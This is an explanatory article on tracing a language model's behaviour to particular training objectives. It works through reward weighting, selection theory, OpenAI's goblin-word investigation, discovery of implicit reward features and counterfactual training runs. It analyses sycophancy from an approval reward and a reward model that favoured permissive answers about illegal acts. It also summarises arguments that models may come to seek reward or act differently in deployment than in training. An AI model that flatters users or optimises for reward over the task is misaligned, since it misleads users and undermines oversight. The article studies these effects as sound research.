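# Attributing a Deployed Model's Behaviour to a Single Training Objective

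## How many objectives shape one model

A large language model is a program that generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its weights, billions of adjustable numbers, determine how probable each next token is, and training adjusts them. Each adjustment is meant to raise or lower some quantity, called a training objective. A deployed chatbot has usually been trained on many objectives, some in turn and some at once. Yet people who use or study these models often attribute a habit to a single objective. They say that a chatbot flatters because training rewarded users' approval, or that it makes up references because next-word prediction favours whatever sounds plausible. These are causal claims, and what they imply depends on how the model was trained before its release.

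### From base model to chatbot

Most developers follow roughly the sequence that OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes for ChatGPT: pretrain a base model, fine-tune it on example responses, then run reinforcement learning.

The pretraining objective is next-word prediction loss, which for each token of the training text is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. Training lowers the average loss. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe a model whose data and intermediate versions they published in full. They pretrained it on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, continued on 100 billion picked to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and finished with 50 or 100 billion more, depending on the model's size, to extend the length of text it can handle.

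Supervised fine-tuning uses pairs of a prompt and a good response. *Select and Improve* (2026) writes the training objective as the sum, over all pairs, of the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the response. That logarithm is the sum of the log-probabilities of the response's tokens, so this is next-word prediction again, on different text. The main practical change is which tokens count towards the loss. For *Rufus-Air*, an open training recipe from Amazon, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned on 44.5 billion tokens, but only 27.0 billion contributed to the loss because they excluded system messages, users' turns and the output of tools.

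Ettinger and colleagues then added preference tuning, which trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. A strong model wrote the better responses, and a much smaller model wrote the worse ones.

In reinforcement learning the model generates its own responses. Each response that it generates for scoring is a rollout. For Ettinger and colleagues the score came from a program that compared mathematical answers with a reference, from test cases run on code, from functions that checked whether a response met the stated constraints, or, for open-ended chat, from a second language model acting as judge. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its published rules and users' liking among the things that it tries to score. A reward signal is one such score among several that developers weight and add to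 make the reward. The quantity that this kind of training raises is then

$$J(\theta)=\sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_k(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $J(\theta)$ is the number that training raises, and $x$ is a prompt from the collection $D$. $\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$ gives the probability of each possible response to $x$, and $y$ is a response, or rollout, sampled from those probabilities. $r_k(x,y)$ is the response's score on the $k$-th of $n$ reward signals (zero if the signal does not apply to the prompt), and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and rollouts. $w_k$ is the signal's coefficient, which developers also call a weight, but it is separate from the model weights $\theta$.

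The last term penalises the model for drifting from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a reference model that is normally a frozen copy of the model from the start of reinforcement learning. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two models' probabilities differ. It is zero when they agree on every response and grows as they differ more. $\beta$ sets how strongly drift is penalised. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, says the penalty is usually included, while *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) treats it as an optional addition to the weighted sum. Ettinger and colleagues dropped it, which amounts to setting $\beta$ to zero, and called that common practice. Earlier training still matters in that case, because the model can only be rewarded for responses it already produces occasionally.

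In a made-up example, correctness has a coefficient of 1 and user approval has a coefficient of 0.5. A blunt, correct answer scores 1 for correctness and 0.2 for approval, for a weighted total of 1.1. A flattering, half-right answer scores 0.6 and 0.9, for a total of 1.05, so training makes the blunt answer more likely. If the approval coefficient rises to 0.7, the totals become 1.14 and 1.23, and training favours the flattering answer even though neither signal measures flattery.

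The coefficient $w_k$ does not measure the influence of signal $k$, however. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), generates several rollouts for one prompt, adds up the rewards of each, and rescales the totals by the group's average and spread before it updates the model's weights. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) considered two rollouts scored on two pass-or-fail signals. If one rollout fails both signals, the other is reinforced by exactly the same amount whether it passes one or both. They also found that when one reward is much easier to earn than the others, the model often maximises that one regardless of the coefficients.

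Real training pipelines are more complicated than the formula. According to the textbook, developers keep revising preference data, safety policies and reward models, so training is rarely a single pass. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each with new post-training (the training that follows pretraining). It often tested many minor changes separately before combining them in one update.

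### Objective, data, stage and intention

When people say "the fine-tuning made it do that", they may mean the objective, the examples or the period of training, and each of these can change without the others. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both use next-word prediction and differ mostly in the text. Ettinger and colleagues even included instructions and worked reasoning in the later part of base training, before any stage called fine-tuning. If a model answers politely because its examples were polite, the data explains the politeness at least as much as the objective does, since the same objective would have produced a rude model from rude examples.

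A stage is a stretch of training with its own data and objective. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) formally defines it as a set of update steps, shaped by the data and by settings such as the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. One stage can combine several reward signals, so knowing that a behaviour appeared during reinforcement learning does not show which signal was responsible, or whether any single one was.

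A model also depends on random choices made during training, such as the order of the data. A number called the seed fixes these choices, so two runs that differ only in their seed can produce somewhat different models. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), which reran part of the training of an earlier open model, OLMo 2, specifies the starting weights, the data and the optimizer (the rule that turns the loss into changes of the weights) for each stage. It also reports that seed 42 fixed the order of the 576 data files in the first stage. Because runs can vary in this way, Liu and colleagues ran one of their comparisons five times and reported the median and the spread.

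A developer's intentions affect a model's weights only through the data and scores chosen to represent them, so the finished model's behaviour is weak evidence of what the developer intended. OpenAI's Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Yet in April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o that unintentionally made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The update's training included an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

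### What counts as a behaviour

Here, a behaviour is something a model does at a measurable rate on a stated set of prompts. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) formally defines this rate as the probability that a model's output has a given yes-or-no property when inputs are drawn from a chosen distribution. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, apply the same idea to a single prompt by generating many responses and measuring the fraction that show the behaviour. Averaging that fraction over the prompts gives the rate.

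The measured rate of a behaviour can depend heavily on the choice of prompts. Suppose a model flatters the user in 2% of its answers to coding questions and in 40% of its comments on users' poems. With the same weights, it flatters 5.8% of the time on a test with nine coding questions for every poem and 21% of the time on an even mixture, and both figures are correct.

The system prompt, the instructions that the operator places before the conversation, matters just as much. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in 390 conversations in which a simulated user kept pressing for agreement, and used another model to judge the transcripts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave in to sycophancy in 27.4% of the conversations with an ordinary system prompt, but in only 3.1% with one that told it to put accuracy first. For Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the rate fell from 64.4% to 7.4%.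 The rates varied by only three to five percentage points between repeat runs, so chance does not explain the drop. OpenAI's first remedy for the sycophantic update in April 2025 was also a new system prompt, which it released before restoring the older model.

Even the user's phrasing affects a model's behaviour. Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, gave nine open-weight models eight versions of each situation. Asking for reassurance often raised the rate of sycophantic answers, and explicitly asking for independent judgment tended to lower it. Comparing a model before and after a change of objective therefore requires the same prompts and system prompt, or the effect of the prompts could be mistaken for the effect of the objective.

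Small tests can also miss a behaviour. If a model does something in one response out of ten thousand, a test of a thousand responses has about a 90% chance of never showing it. Jones and colleagues point out that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of prompts, while deployed models process billions a day. When people say an older model never did something, it is often because the tests were too small to show it.

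A trait is a disposition, such as warmth or caution, that observers infer from several related behaviours. Sycophancy is one such trait, which Pulipaka and colleagues split into seven rules. Under the ordinary system prompt, the models broke the rule against yielding to pressure alone in 33% of conversations on average, and the rule on weighing evidence fairly in 18%. They never broke the rule that a model should revise its view when good new evidence arrives. A single score for sycophancy hides these differences, and an objective might affect one component without affecting the others.

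### One set of weights

Each training step makes small changes to a model's weights, whatever the objective. Chang and colleagues trained one network with 106 billion weights in eight successive stages. They warn that the order of the stages does not protect earlier gains, because every later stage updates the same weights. The model's scores kept changing in later stages. On Multi-challenge, a benchmark of multi-turn conversation that the instruction-following stage had targeted, the model scored 55.8 after that stage and 65.8 at the end, after four more stages devoted to tool use and open-ended quality. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, its score fell from 67.8 after the coding-agent stage to 65.6, though the drop may be noise.

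A weight that starts at 0.20 and ends at 0.31 could have got there in many ways. For example, pretraining might have moved it to 0.35, fine-tuning back to 0.28 and reinforcement learning up to 0.31. The finished model stores only the final value, with no record of how each stage changed it. Developers can save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights made during training, to see what changed during a stage. But checkpoints don't show which of several reward signals caused a change, or how later training would have gone without it.

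Several developers now train separate models for separate purposes and then merge them, so the contributions of the different objectives don't stay apart. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one expert for reasoning and tool use and another for helpfulness, safety and conversation. The developers merge the experts into a single student by distillation, in which the student generates responses and learns to match the token probabilities of whichever expert covers the task. According to *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), reports on leading models, including those of DeepSeek and NVIDIA, describe using the same technique. A reward used to train an expert can therefore shape the deployed model without ever having scored one of its responses. In *Motif 3* (2026), where seven specialists teach one student, the developers switched off automatic scoring during merging, so the rewards that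 had shaped the specialists played no direct part in the final objective. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) uses twelve specialists, and imitation is the entire objective of its merging stage.

With no labels to read off, a statement about where a behaviour came from has to rest on other evidence, and the evidence it needs depends on its meaning. OpenAI, for example, traced its models' habit of mentioning goblins largely to one reward signal in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). Someone who says that "this objective caused this behaviour" may be making any of four claims:

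1. Training on the objective rewarded the behaviour, in that responses with it scored better than responses without it.
2. The behaviour would be absent, or clearly rarer, if developers had trained the same model without the objective.
3. The objective deserves a definite share of the credit, say two thirds of the rise in the behaviour's rate, with other causes accounting for the rest.
4. The objective acts through a known mechanism, so that researchers can point to what it changed inside the network and show that this change produces the behaviour.

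## Whether the behaviour was rewarded or came along with what was

The claim that training rewarded a behaviour can mean that responses showing the behaviour scored better on average than responses without it or, more strongly, that the behaviour itself raised the score. For example, if a chatbot's long answers earn high rewards, the reward model, a network that predicts which response people would prefer, may score answers higher for being long, or the long answers may be more accurate.

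### Selection of and selection for

The philosopher Elliott Sober drew this distinction for natural selection in 1984 and restated it briefly in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (2008). There is selection *of* a trait when individuals with it are fitter on average than those without it, whether or not the trait causes the difference. There is selection *for* the trait when having it causes individuals to survive and reproduce better.

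*From Toys to Games* describes Sober's example of a child's toy with four platforms, whose holes get narrower towards the base, and balls of different sizes and colours. Shaking the toy sends the smallest balls to the bottom. If all the smallest balls are green and no others are, only green balls reach the bottom. There has been selection of green balls, but selection only for small ones. Because size and colour go together perfectly in this batch, counting the balls at the bottom cannot show which of the two mattered. Repainting some balls would show this, because a small ball painted red still falls through and a large ball painted green stays where it was.

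Sober was replying to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who argued that statements about selection for a trait need either a Mother Nature with intentions or general laws about which traits are fitter, and that neither exists. Sober answered that causal facts make such statements true. Fodor accepted this for the toy, where the structure of the machine determines what gets through. Reinforcement learning is closer to the toy than to a wild population in this respect, because a scoring procedure does the sorting, and developers can run it again on any text.

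Sober also insists that selection for a trait depends on the environment, which for him includes the organism's other traits. The same should hold for responses. A joke may raise the score of a casual reply and lower the score of a medical one, so the claim that the reward favours jokes is incomplete unless it specifies the kind of reply.

Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, criticised biologists for breaking an organism into separate traits and then proposing, for each one, a story about why selection favoured it. Spandrels are the tapering triangular spaces that appear wherever a dome rests on rounded arches, though in St Mark's in Venice mosaics fill them so well that a visitor might think the builders made the spaces for the mosaics. Explaining each of a chatbot's habits by a separate reward can be the same mistake. If a model apologises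 often and puts everything in numbered lists, a single preference for answers that look careful could have produced both habits, and either could have come from the pretraining text without any reward.

### The covariance identity

For reinforcement learning, the weak reading has an exact form, at least for one small update under idealised conditions. Take a single prompt, and suppose that training can adjust the probability of each possible response separately. Let $\pi(y)$ be the probability of response $y$, $R(y)$ its total reward, and $\bar R=\sum_y \pi(y)R(y)$ the average reward. Under the replicator equation, which game theorists use for populations of competing types,

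$$\frac{d\pi(y)}{dt}=\pi(y)\,\big(R(y)-\bar R\big),$$

where $t$ is the amount of training. A response becomes more probable if it scores above the average, and it does so in proportion to how probable it already is. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) derives this equation for natural gradient ascent, a form of training that measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change.

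Now let $b(y)$ be 1 if response $y$ shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. The behaviour's probability is $p=\sum_y \pi(y)b(y)$. Adding up the replicator equation over all responses that show the behaviour gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=\sum_y b(y)\,\pi(y)\,\big(R(y)-\bar R\big)=\mathbb{E}[bR]-\mathbb{E}[b]\,\mathbb{E}[R]=\mathrm{Cov}(b,R).$$

The rate at which the behaviour spreads equals its covariance with the reward. Because $b$ is always 0 or 1, the covariance can also take the form

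$$\mathrm{Cov}(b,R)=p\,(1-p)\,\big(\bar R_{1}-\bar R_{0}\big),$$

where $\bar R_1$ is the mean reward of responses with the behaviour and $\bar R_0$ is the mean reward of the rest.

Suppose that 2% of a model's responses to some prompt mention a goblin, and that these score 0.1 higher on average than the others. Their share then grows at a rate of $0.02\times0.98\times0.1=0.00196$, so one unit of training at that rate raises it from 2% to about 2.2%. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) gives a version for whole steps, which multiplies each probability by the exponential of its reward and then rescales. If every goblin response scored exactly 0.1 more than every other response, one such step would raise the share to 2.21%. At a starting share of 50%, the same advantage would give a rate of 0.025, almost thirteen times as high. A rare habit can therefore have a steady advantage for a long time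 before anyone notices.

The total reward is a weighted sum of reward signals, $R=\sum_k w_k r_k$, and covariance splits over a sum:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(b,R)=\sum_k w_k\,\mathrm{Cov}(b,r_k).$$

Suppose correctness has a coefficient of 1 and user approval a coefficient of 0.5, and the goblin responses average 0.05 lower on correctness and 0.3 higher on approval. Correctness then contributes $-0.00098$ and approval $+0.00294$, which add up to the same 0.00196. With approval alone, goblin responses would have spread 1.5 times as fast. A penalty for drifting from the reference model would add another term, which is zero at the start of reinforcement learning because the trained model and the reference model are still identical.

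Actual training only approximates this. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* calls ordinary gradient ascent a "warped" version of the replicator equation. The score that is converted into a response's probability changes in proportion to both that probability and the response's advantage. This slows rare responses further and can occasionally move a behaviour's rate in the direction opposite to the sign of its covariance. According to *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (2022), training on sampled actions follows the replicator equation on average, to a first approximation, but with random fluctuation. With eight rollouts per prompt, a behaviour at 2% is absent from about 85% of the groups, so those groups contain no comparison between responses with and without it.

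The covariance also needs to be computed within each prompt before averaging over prompts. Suppose a model mentions goblins in half its fantasy stories, which all score 0.9, and never in its tax advice, which always scores 0.4. If we pool equal numbers of each, mentioning goblins correlates with high reward (the covariance is 0.0625). But within each prompt every response scores the same, so the reward doesn't make goblin mentions more common.

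Actual training departs most from the assumption that each response can be adjusted separately. The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that favours a word in one context can also make it more likely in others, including those where training never rewarded it.

### Editing the feature and scoring again

The identity holds regardless of why the goblin responses score higher. If a reward model rewards humour, and goblins occur mostly in humorous responses, the covariance can be exactly the same as if it rewarded the word "goblin". In both cases there is selection of goblins, but only in the second is there selection for them. Sober points out that, in biology, facts about selection of a trait are enough to predict how its frequency will change. But they do not identify the feature that earned the reward, and a developer who penalises the wrong feature may leave the incentive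 in place.

To test whether a feature was itself rewarded, a researcher can change only that feature in a response and score the response again. For example, they might replace "a little goblin in your cache" with "a little glitch in your cache" in many responses. If goblin responses originally scored 0.1 higher than others but the replacement lowers the score by only 0.02 on average, most of the gap comes from other features that accompany the word. Scoring the edited text on each reward signal separately shows which signal the word affects.

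It is difficult to change only one thing at a time. Deleting a whole metaphor also shortens the response, and a clumsy replacement can lower the score for reasons unrelated to goblins. It helps to add the feature to responses that lack it, as well as removing it from those that have it, and to compare the results with neutral edits of similar size. The researcher also has to decide whether to test the word "goblin", by swapping in "badger", or metaphor in general, by replacing the goblin metaphor with a plain statement.

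Researchers already probe reward models in this way. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) describes how Jiang and colleagues varied chosen attributes of responses, such as helpfulness and verbosity, and observed the effect on the reward model's preference. It also describes how Christian and colleagues searched a reward model's entire vocabulary for the best- and worst-scoring tokens. Such a search could flag "goblin" even if nobody had suspected it, though a word's score on its own may differ from its effect inside a long answer.

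### OpenAI's goblin investigation

OpenAI's April 2026 account of the goblins starts in November 2025, when users complained after the launch of GPT-5.1 that the model was overfamiliar. OpenAI looked into the model's verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for those words to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The timing pointed to the new model, but a new model differs from the old one in too many ways for timing alone to identify the training objective responsible.

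The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found where it was concentrated. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Nerdy responses therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions per response as other responses. OpenAI took this concentration as evidence against a general internet trend as the cause, because it would have expected such a trend to spread more evenly.

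However, the personality worked through a system prompt that asked for playful language and enjoyment of the world's strangeness. OpenAI accepts that this prompt explains part of the quirk, and the prompt could have produced some goblin mentions without any special reward. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reported that Nerdy "drove" 66.7% of the mentions, but that figure is the share that occurred under Nerdy, not the share caused by training on the Nerdy reward.

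OpenAI audited the training by using Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. One reward signal stood out, which OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality. It tended to score outputs with creature words higher, with a positive difference in 76.2% of the audited datasets. Because the audit compared outputs for the same task instead of pooling different prompts, it is good evidence of selection for creature words. It does not give the covariance, because OpenAI reports how often the difference was positive but not how large it was.

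OpenAI goes further and concludes that it unknowingly gave particularly high rewards to metaphors with creatures. This is a claim of selection for the creature metaphors themselves, which the comparison cannot establish. The signal was meant to reward a playful style, and a playful answer is more likely to contain a goblin whether or not the goblin adds to its score. The post reports no test that changed only the creature words and scored the answers again. OpenAI may well be right, since a scorer meant to reward nerdy playfulness could easily give a higher score for a gremlin, but the published evidence fits both explanations.

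A reward for Nerdy answers does not by itself explain mentions of goblins in other answers. OpenAI tracked these mentions during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same relative proportion in both conditions. To use invented numbers, if mentions rose from 4% to 8% with the prompt, they would rise from 0.05% to 0.1% without it. Developers applied the reward only in the Nerdy condition, so it did not directly contribute to the covariance elsewhere. Training would produce equal relative growth if it raised the odds of these words by the same factor in every context. OpenAI cautiously concludes that the habit transferred from Nerdy training. The parallel rise fits that conclusion, but any other change that made creature words generally more likely would look similar.

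Later training could amplify the habit. Once some rewarded answers contained the tic, it appeared in more rollouts, and some rollouts became examples for supervised fine-tuning, which made the model still more likely to produce it. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Fine-tuning on such examples directly raises the probability of these words because it trains the model to predict the next word. By GPT-5.5, both the reward and next-word prediction may have been sustaining a habit that the reward had started.

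After OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins and gremlins less often. That drop shows the effect of withdrawing a system prompt, since the reward had already shaped GPT-5.4's weights. GPT-5.5 never launched with the personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI had begun training it before finding the cause. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex not to talk about creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the query, as quoted by The Decoder. OpenAI also published a command that let users remove the instruction.

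In training, OpenAI both removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the data, so if the goblins disappeared, that would not show which step was responsible. The post does not report retraining a model with only the reward removed, which would show whether the goblins depended on it. It also does not identify any change inside the network. Of the four claims about cause, the investigation therefore supports the weak reading of one, that training rewarded the behaviour. It makes it plausible that the goblins would have been rarer without the reward, but leaves open how much of the behaviour was due to the reward and by what mechanism.

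### Finding rewarded features without a list

OpenAI knew which words to look for because people had noticed them. Chen and colleagues try to discover which features a reward favours without starting from a list of candidates. They call these features implicit objectives, and each is a property that a sentence can describe, such as giving more specific advice. Their method, Obj-Disco, needs a series of checkpoints from the training run and access to the reward scores.

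Obj-Disco builds its description one feature at a time. It first finds the prompts on which the current list of features predicts the reward worst. A language model then reads the responses that successive checkpoints gave to those prompts and proposes trends that might explain the error. Obj-Disco picks the proposal that most reduces the error, but keeps it only if other language models, working from the description alone, give similar scores and the feature changes predictably over training. This produces a short weighted list of features that approximates the reward.

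To evaluate a list, Chen and colleagues trained a new model on the listed features and divided the original reward it earned by the amount earned by a model trained on that reward directly. Obj-Disco consistently exceeded 90%, both with rewards the researchers had built from three known features and with publicly available reward models. This is better evidence than a correlation, because if the listed features only accompanied what the reward measures, training hard on them could increase those features without increasing the reward, which would lower the score. But the measure doesn't account for the reward a model earns before training. If an untrained model earned 0.6 and the model trained on the original reward earned 0.8, the untrained model would already score 75%.

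In another test, people saw a response from the original trained model and chose the most similar of four other responses. They picked the one from the model trained on Obj-Disco's list 35.6% of the time, compared with 27.1% for the better of two simpler discovery methods and 20.6% for the base model. Chance would give 25%, so the list captures some of the behaviour but is far from reproducing it.

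The most useful result for attribution comes from a reward model meant to encourage helpfulness. In 58.8% of 34 trials, Obj-Disco found at least one feature that another language model judged to be misaligned. A representative list contained more specific advice (with a weight of 0.35), longer responses (0.27) and greater "permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts" (0.08). A simpler method that proposed all its features at once from a random sample never found a misaligned one. Using a fixed list of fifteen human-written features revealed one in 44.1% of trials, not far below Obj-Disco's rate. The intermediate checkpoints also seemed to help, though the data are limited. The full method found the misaligned behaviour in three of four trials, while a version with only the first and last checkpoints found it in one.

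Chen and colleagues acknowledge how much computing the method requires and that its language-model judges may be biased. Features that always rise together are also hard to separate by observation alone. A weight of 0.08 on permissiveness may mean that the reward model rewards permissiveness itself, or that it rewards compliance and permissive answers tend to comply with the request. The list supplies candidates for the editing test, which can distinguish between these explanations.

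### Whether a model comes to aim at reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argues against inferring from "training rewarded flattery" that "the model flatters in order to get reward", as people often do. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward, and he thinks reinforcement learning will not generally produce such agents. His argument concerns methods that adjust a model's behaviour directly in response to reward, including the common algorithm PPO.

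Turner reasons that reward arrives after an action and strengthens the computations that led to it. Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot does this, its computations are mostly about rubbish and bins, so training reinforces those. Reward could strengthen thoughts about the button only if those thoughts had already influenced the robot's actions. The robot may later learn what the button does and still have no motive to press it.

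Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward gives no reason to expect agents that want reward, even though such agents might seem likely to get the most. In an example much like Sober's toy, an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and only the goal is red. Training that favours high reward then equally favours heading for the goal and heading for anything red. (Sober would call the red objects a case of "selection of".) Both aims earn as much reward in training as aiming at reward itself, so selection doesn't favour that aim over the others. Turner adds that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing creatures that aim at it above all.

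The argument is weaker where the aims favour different behaviour during training. In the comments on Turner's essay, Lukas Finnveden argued that a reward based on human feedback always differs slightly from any other reasonable target. A model could therefore almost always earn slightly more reward by predicting which answer the human will rate highest, and training would favour that reasoning. Steve Byrnes replied that a slight advantage in reward need not be decisive, because other features of the training method can favour a different solution. He expected that an agent whose early rewards coincide with finished tasks might end up with reward, task completion or both as its goal, and he would have softened Turner's claim to say that agents won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward. The arguments given seem to support that softer version. Turner said that he had not analysed reinforcement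 learning that starts from a pretrained language model. This matters for chatbots because their pretraining text includes long discussions of reward, which may lead them to produce reasoning about reward that training could strengthen from the start.

A later post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, treats the question as one of selection in general and predicts that AIs will have the motivations, or other patterns of thought, that lead to behaviour that gets those patterns selected. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, emphasises that different motivations can produce nearly identical behaviour in training but radically different results in deployment. It also concedes that the selection model omits the effect of an AI's own reflection on its motives. The covariance identity shows why reward may fail to separate motivations. If two motivations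 lead to the same responses on every training prompt, they earn the same rewards, so reward favours neither.

Distinguishing a habit from an attempt to earn reward requires prompts on which the two would lead to different responses. A model that flatters because it expects a good rating should stop when it has reason to believe the rater dislikes flattery, while a model that flatters out of habit should continue. GPT-5.5's references to goblins look more like a habit. They appeared in Codex without the Nerdy prompt, even though the reward had applied only when that prompt was present, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to keep them out.

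## Whether the behaviour would be there without the objective

Training can reward a behaviour that the model would have shown anyway, and OpenAI's goblin investigation did not rule this out. Settling the question requires a counterfactual run, which is a training run that differs from the actual one in the objective under test.

### Two potential outcomes

Let $Y(1)$ be the rate of a behaviour in the model trained with the objective, and $Y(0)$ its rate, on the same prompts, in the model trained without it. Statisticians call these potential outcomes, and define the causal effect as the difference between them:

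$$\tau = Y(1)-Y(0).$$

If a model mentions goblins in 2% of its answers with a reward signal and would have mentioned them in 0.5% without it, the effect of the signal is 1.5 percentage points. The claim that the behaviour would be absent without the objective means that $Y(0)$, the rate without the signal, is close to zero.

Zhang and colleagues apply this framework to training stages, and point out that we observe only one of the two outcomes for any final model. Anyone with access to the deployed model can measure $Y(1)$, but $Y(0)$ belongs to a model that nobody trained. A checkpoint from before the stage is a poor substitute for that model because it hasn't been through the later stages. Suppose a model flatters in 10% of its replies before reinforcement learning, 25% after it, and 15% after a further stage of safety training. Without reinforcement learning, the safety training might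 have left the rate at 10% or cut it to 4%, and we can't tell which from the checkpoint.

Medicine has the same problem, since a patient either receives a heart transplant or does not. *Causal Inference* (2024), a textbook by Hernán and Robins, explains how randomised trials get around it. The trials assign transplants at random, so the treated patients would have been expected to die at the same rate as the untreated patients if they had not received one. Comparing the two groups therefore gives the average effect over many patients. Developers have one advantage, which is that they can copy a checkpoint exactly and train one copy with the objective and one without it. However, a small difference between the copies does not prove that the objective had no effect, since another objective may have produced the behaviour in the copy trained without it.

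### What "without" can mean

Zhang and colleagues define "without" as skipping every update in one training stage and running the other stages as usual. Skipping reinforcement learning removes all its reward signals at once, along with the practice on its prompts. The definition is hardly informative for pretraining, because fine-tuning would then start from random weights. The resulting model couldn't write a sentence, so it would lack flattery and nearly every other behaviour, and pretraining would count as a cause of nearly everything.

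A developer could instead replace the stage with a neutral one of equal length, such as the same number of updates on ordinary conversations. This controls for the effect of training for longer. Suppose the model flatters in 30% of replies after the actual stage, 12% if the developer skips it, and 18% after the neutral stage. The actual stage then adds 18 percentage points compared with skipping it, but 12 compared with the neutral stage. It is hard to find a stage that is neutral for every behaviour, because the replacement conversations contain patterns that the model can also learn.

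To test a single reward signal, the natural comparison keeps the stage and sets that signal's coefficient to zero. Suppose the coefficients are 0.6 for correctness, 0.3 for user approval and 0.1 for safety. Removing approval leaves 0.6 and 0.1. Writing $\bar r_c$ and $\bar r_s$ for the average correctness and safety scores, training now raises

$$0.6\,\bar r_c+0.1\,\bar r_s-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\;\approx\;0.7\left(0.857\,\bar r_c+0.143\,\bar r_s-\frac{\beta}{0.7}\,\mathrm{KL}\right).$$

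The right-hand side shows the same objective with the coefficients rescaled to add up to 1. The penalty for drifting from the reference model is now 1.43 times as strong, relative to the total reward, as in the actual run. The developer can avoid this by rescaling the coefficients to 0.857 and 0.143 and leaving $\beta$ alone, but correctness and safety then each count for 43% more than before, so both options change something besides approval.

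The choice can matter a good deal. If training reached the highest possible value of the objective, the probability of each response would be

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta},$$

where $R(y)$ is its total reward. Take $\beta=0.1$ and a reference model that is equally likely to give a blunt answer or a flattering one. The flattering answer scores 0.2 lower on correctness, 0.5 higher on approval and the same on safety. With all three signals, the trained model flatters 57% of the time. Without approval it flatters 23% of the time if the developer leaves the other coefficients alone, and 15% if the developer rescales them. The effect of the approval signal is therefore 34 points or 42 points.

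GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, so rescaling the rewards makes no difference. Removing a signal still strengthens the others. If the three signals vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, removing approval reduces the standard deviation of the total from $\sqrt{0.46}\approx0.68$ to $\sqrt{0.37}\approx0.61$. A given difference in correctness then has about 11% more effect on the normalised reward. The developer also has to decide what to do with prompts on which only approval distinguished the responses, because the model would no longer learn anything from them.

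### Ill-defined and fat-handed interventions

Epidemiologists have argued over a similar ambiguity for years. In *Does obesity shorten life?*, Hernán and Taubman (2008) objected that studies estimating the effect of obesity on mortality do not specify how people's body mass index (BMI, weight adjusted for height) would be changed. They argued that different methods could lead to different mortality even if they gave the same person the same BMI. Until someone specifies a method, such as exercise or liposuction, "the effect of a BMI of 20" may have no single value. "Safety training made the model evasive" is vague in the same way, because safety training could mean examples of refusals, a reward signal, or both.

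Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016), in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, thought this standard too strict. They argued that if states such as obesity or high blood pressure can't count as causes, epidemiologists can no longer study the causes of disease, only interventions.

The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele (2018), in an appendix to *On well-defined hypothetical interventions in the potential outcomes framework*, counts a hypothetical intervention as well defined if the state it specifies, together with the rest of the world and the laws of nature, fixes one outcome, or one distribution of outcomes, for each individual. Making a town 30 degrees instead of 40 fails this test because the wind, the air pressure and the temperature of neighbouring towns might also have to differ, in any of many ways. Giving a patient pill A instead of pill B comes much closer, though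 it may still matter whether the patient takes it in the morning or the evening.

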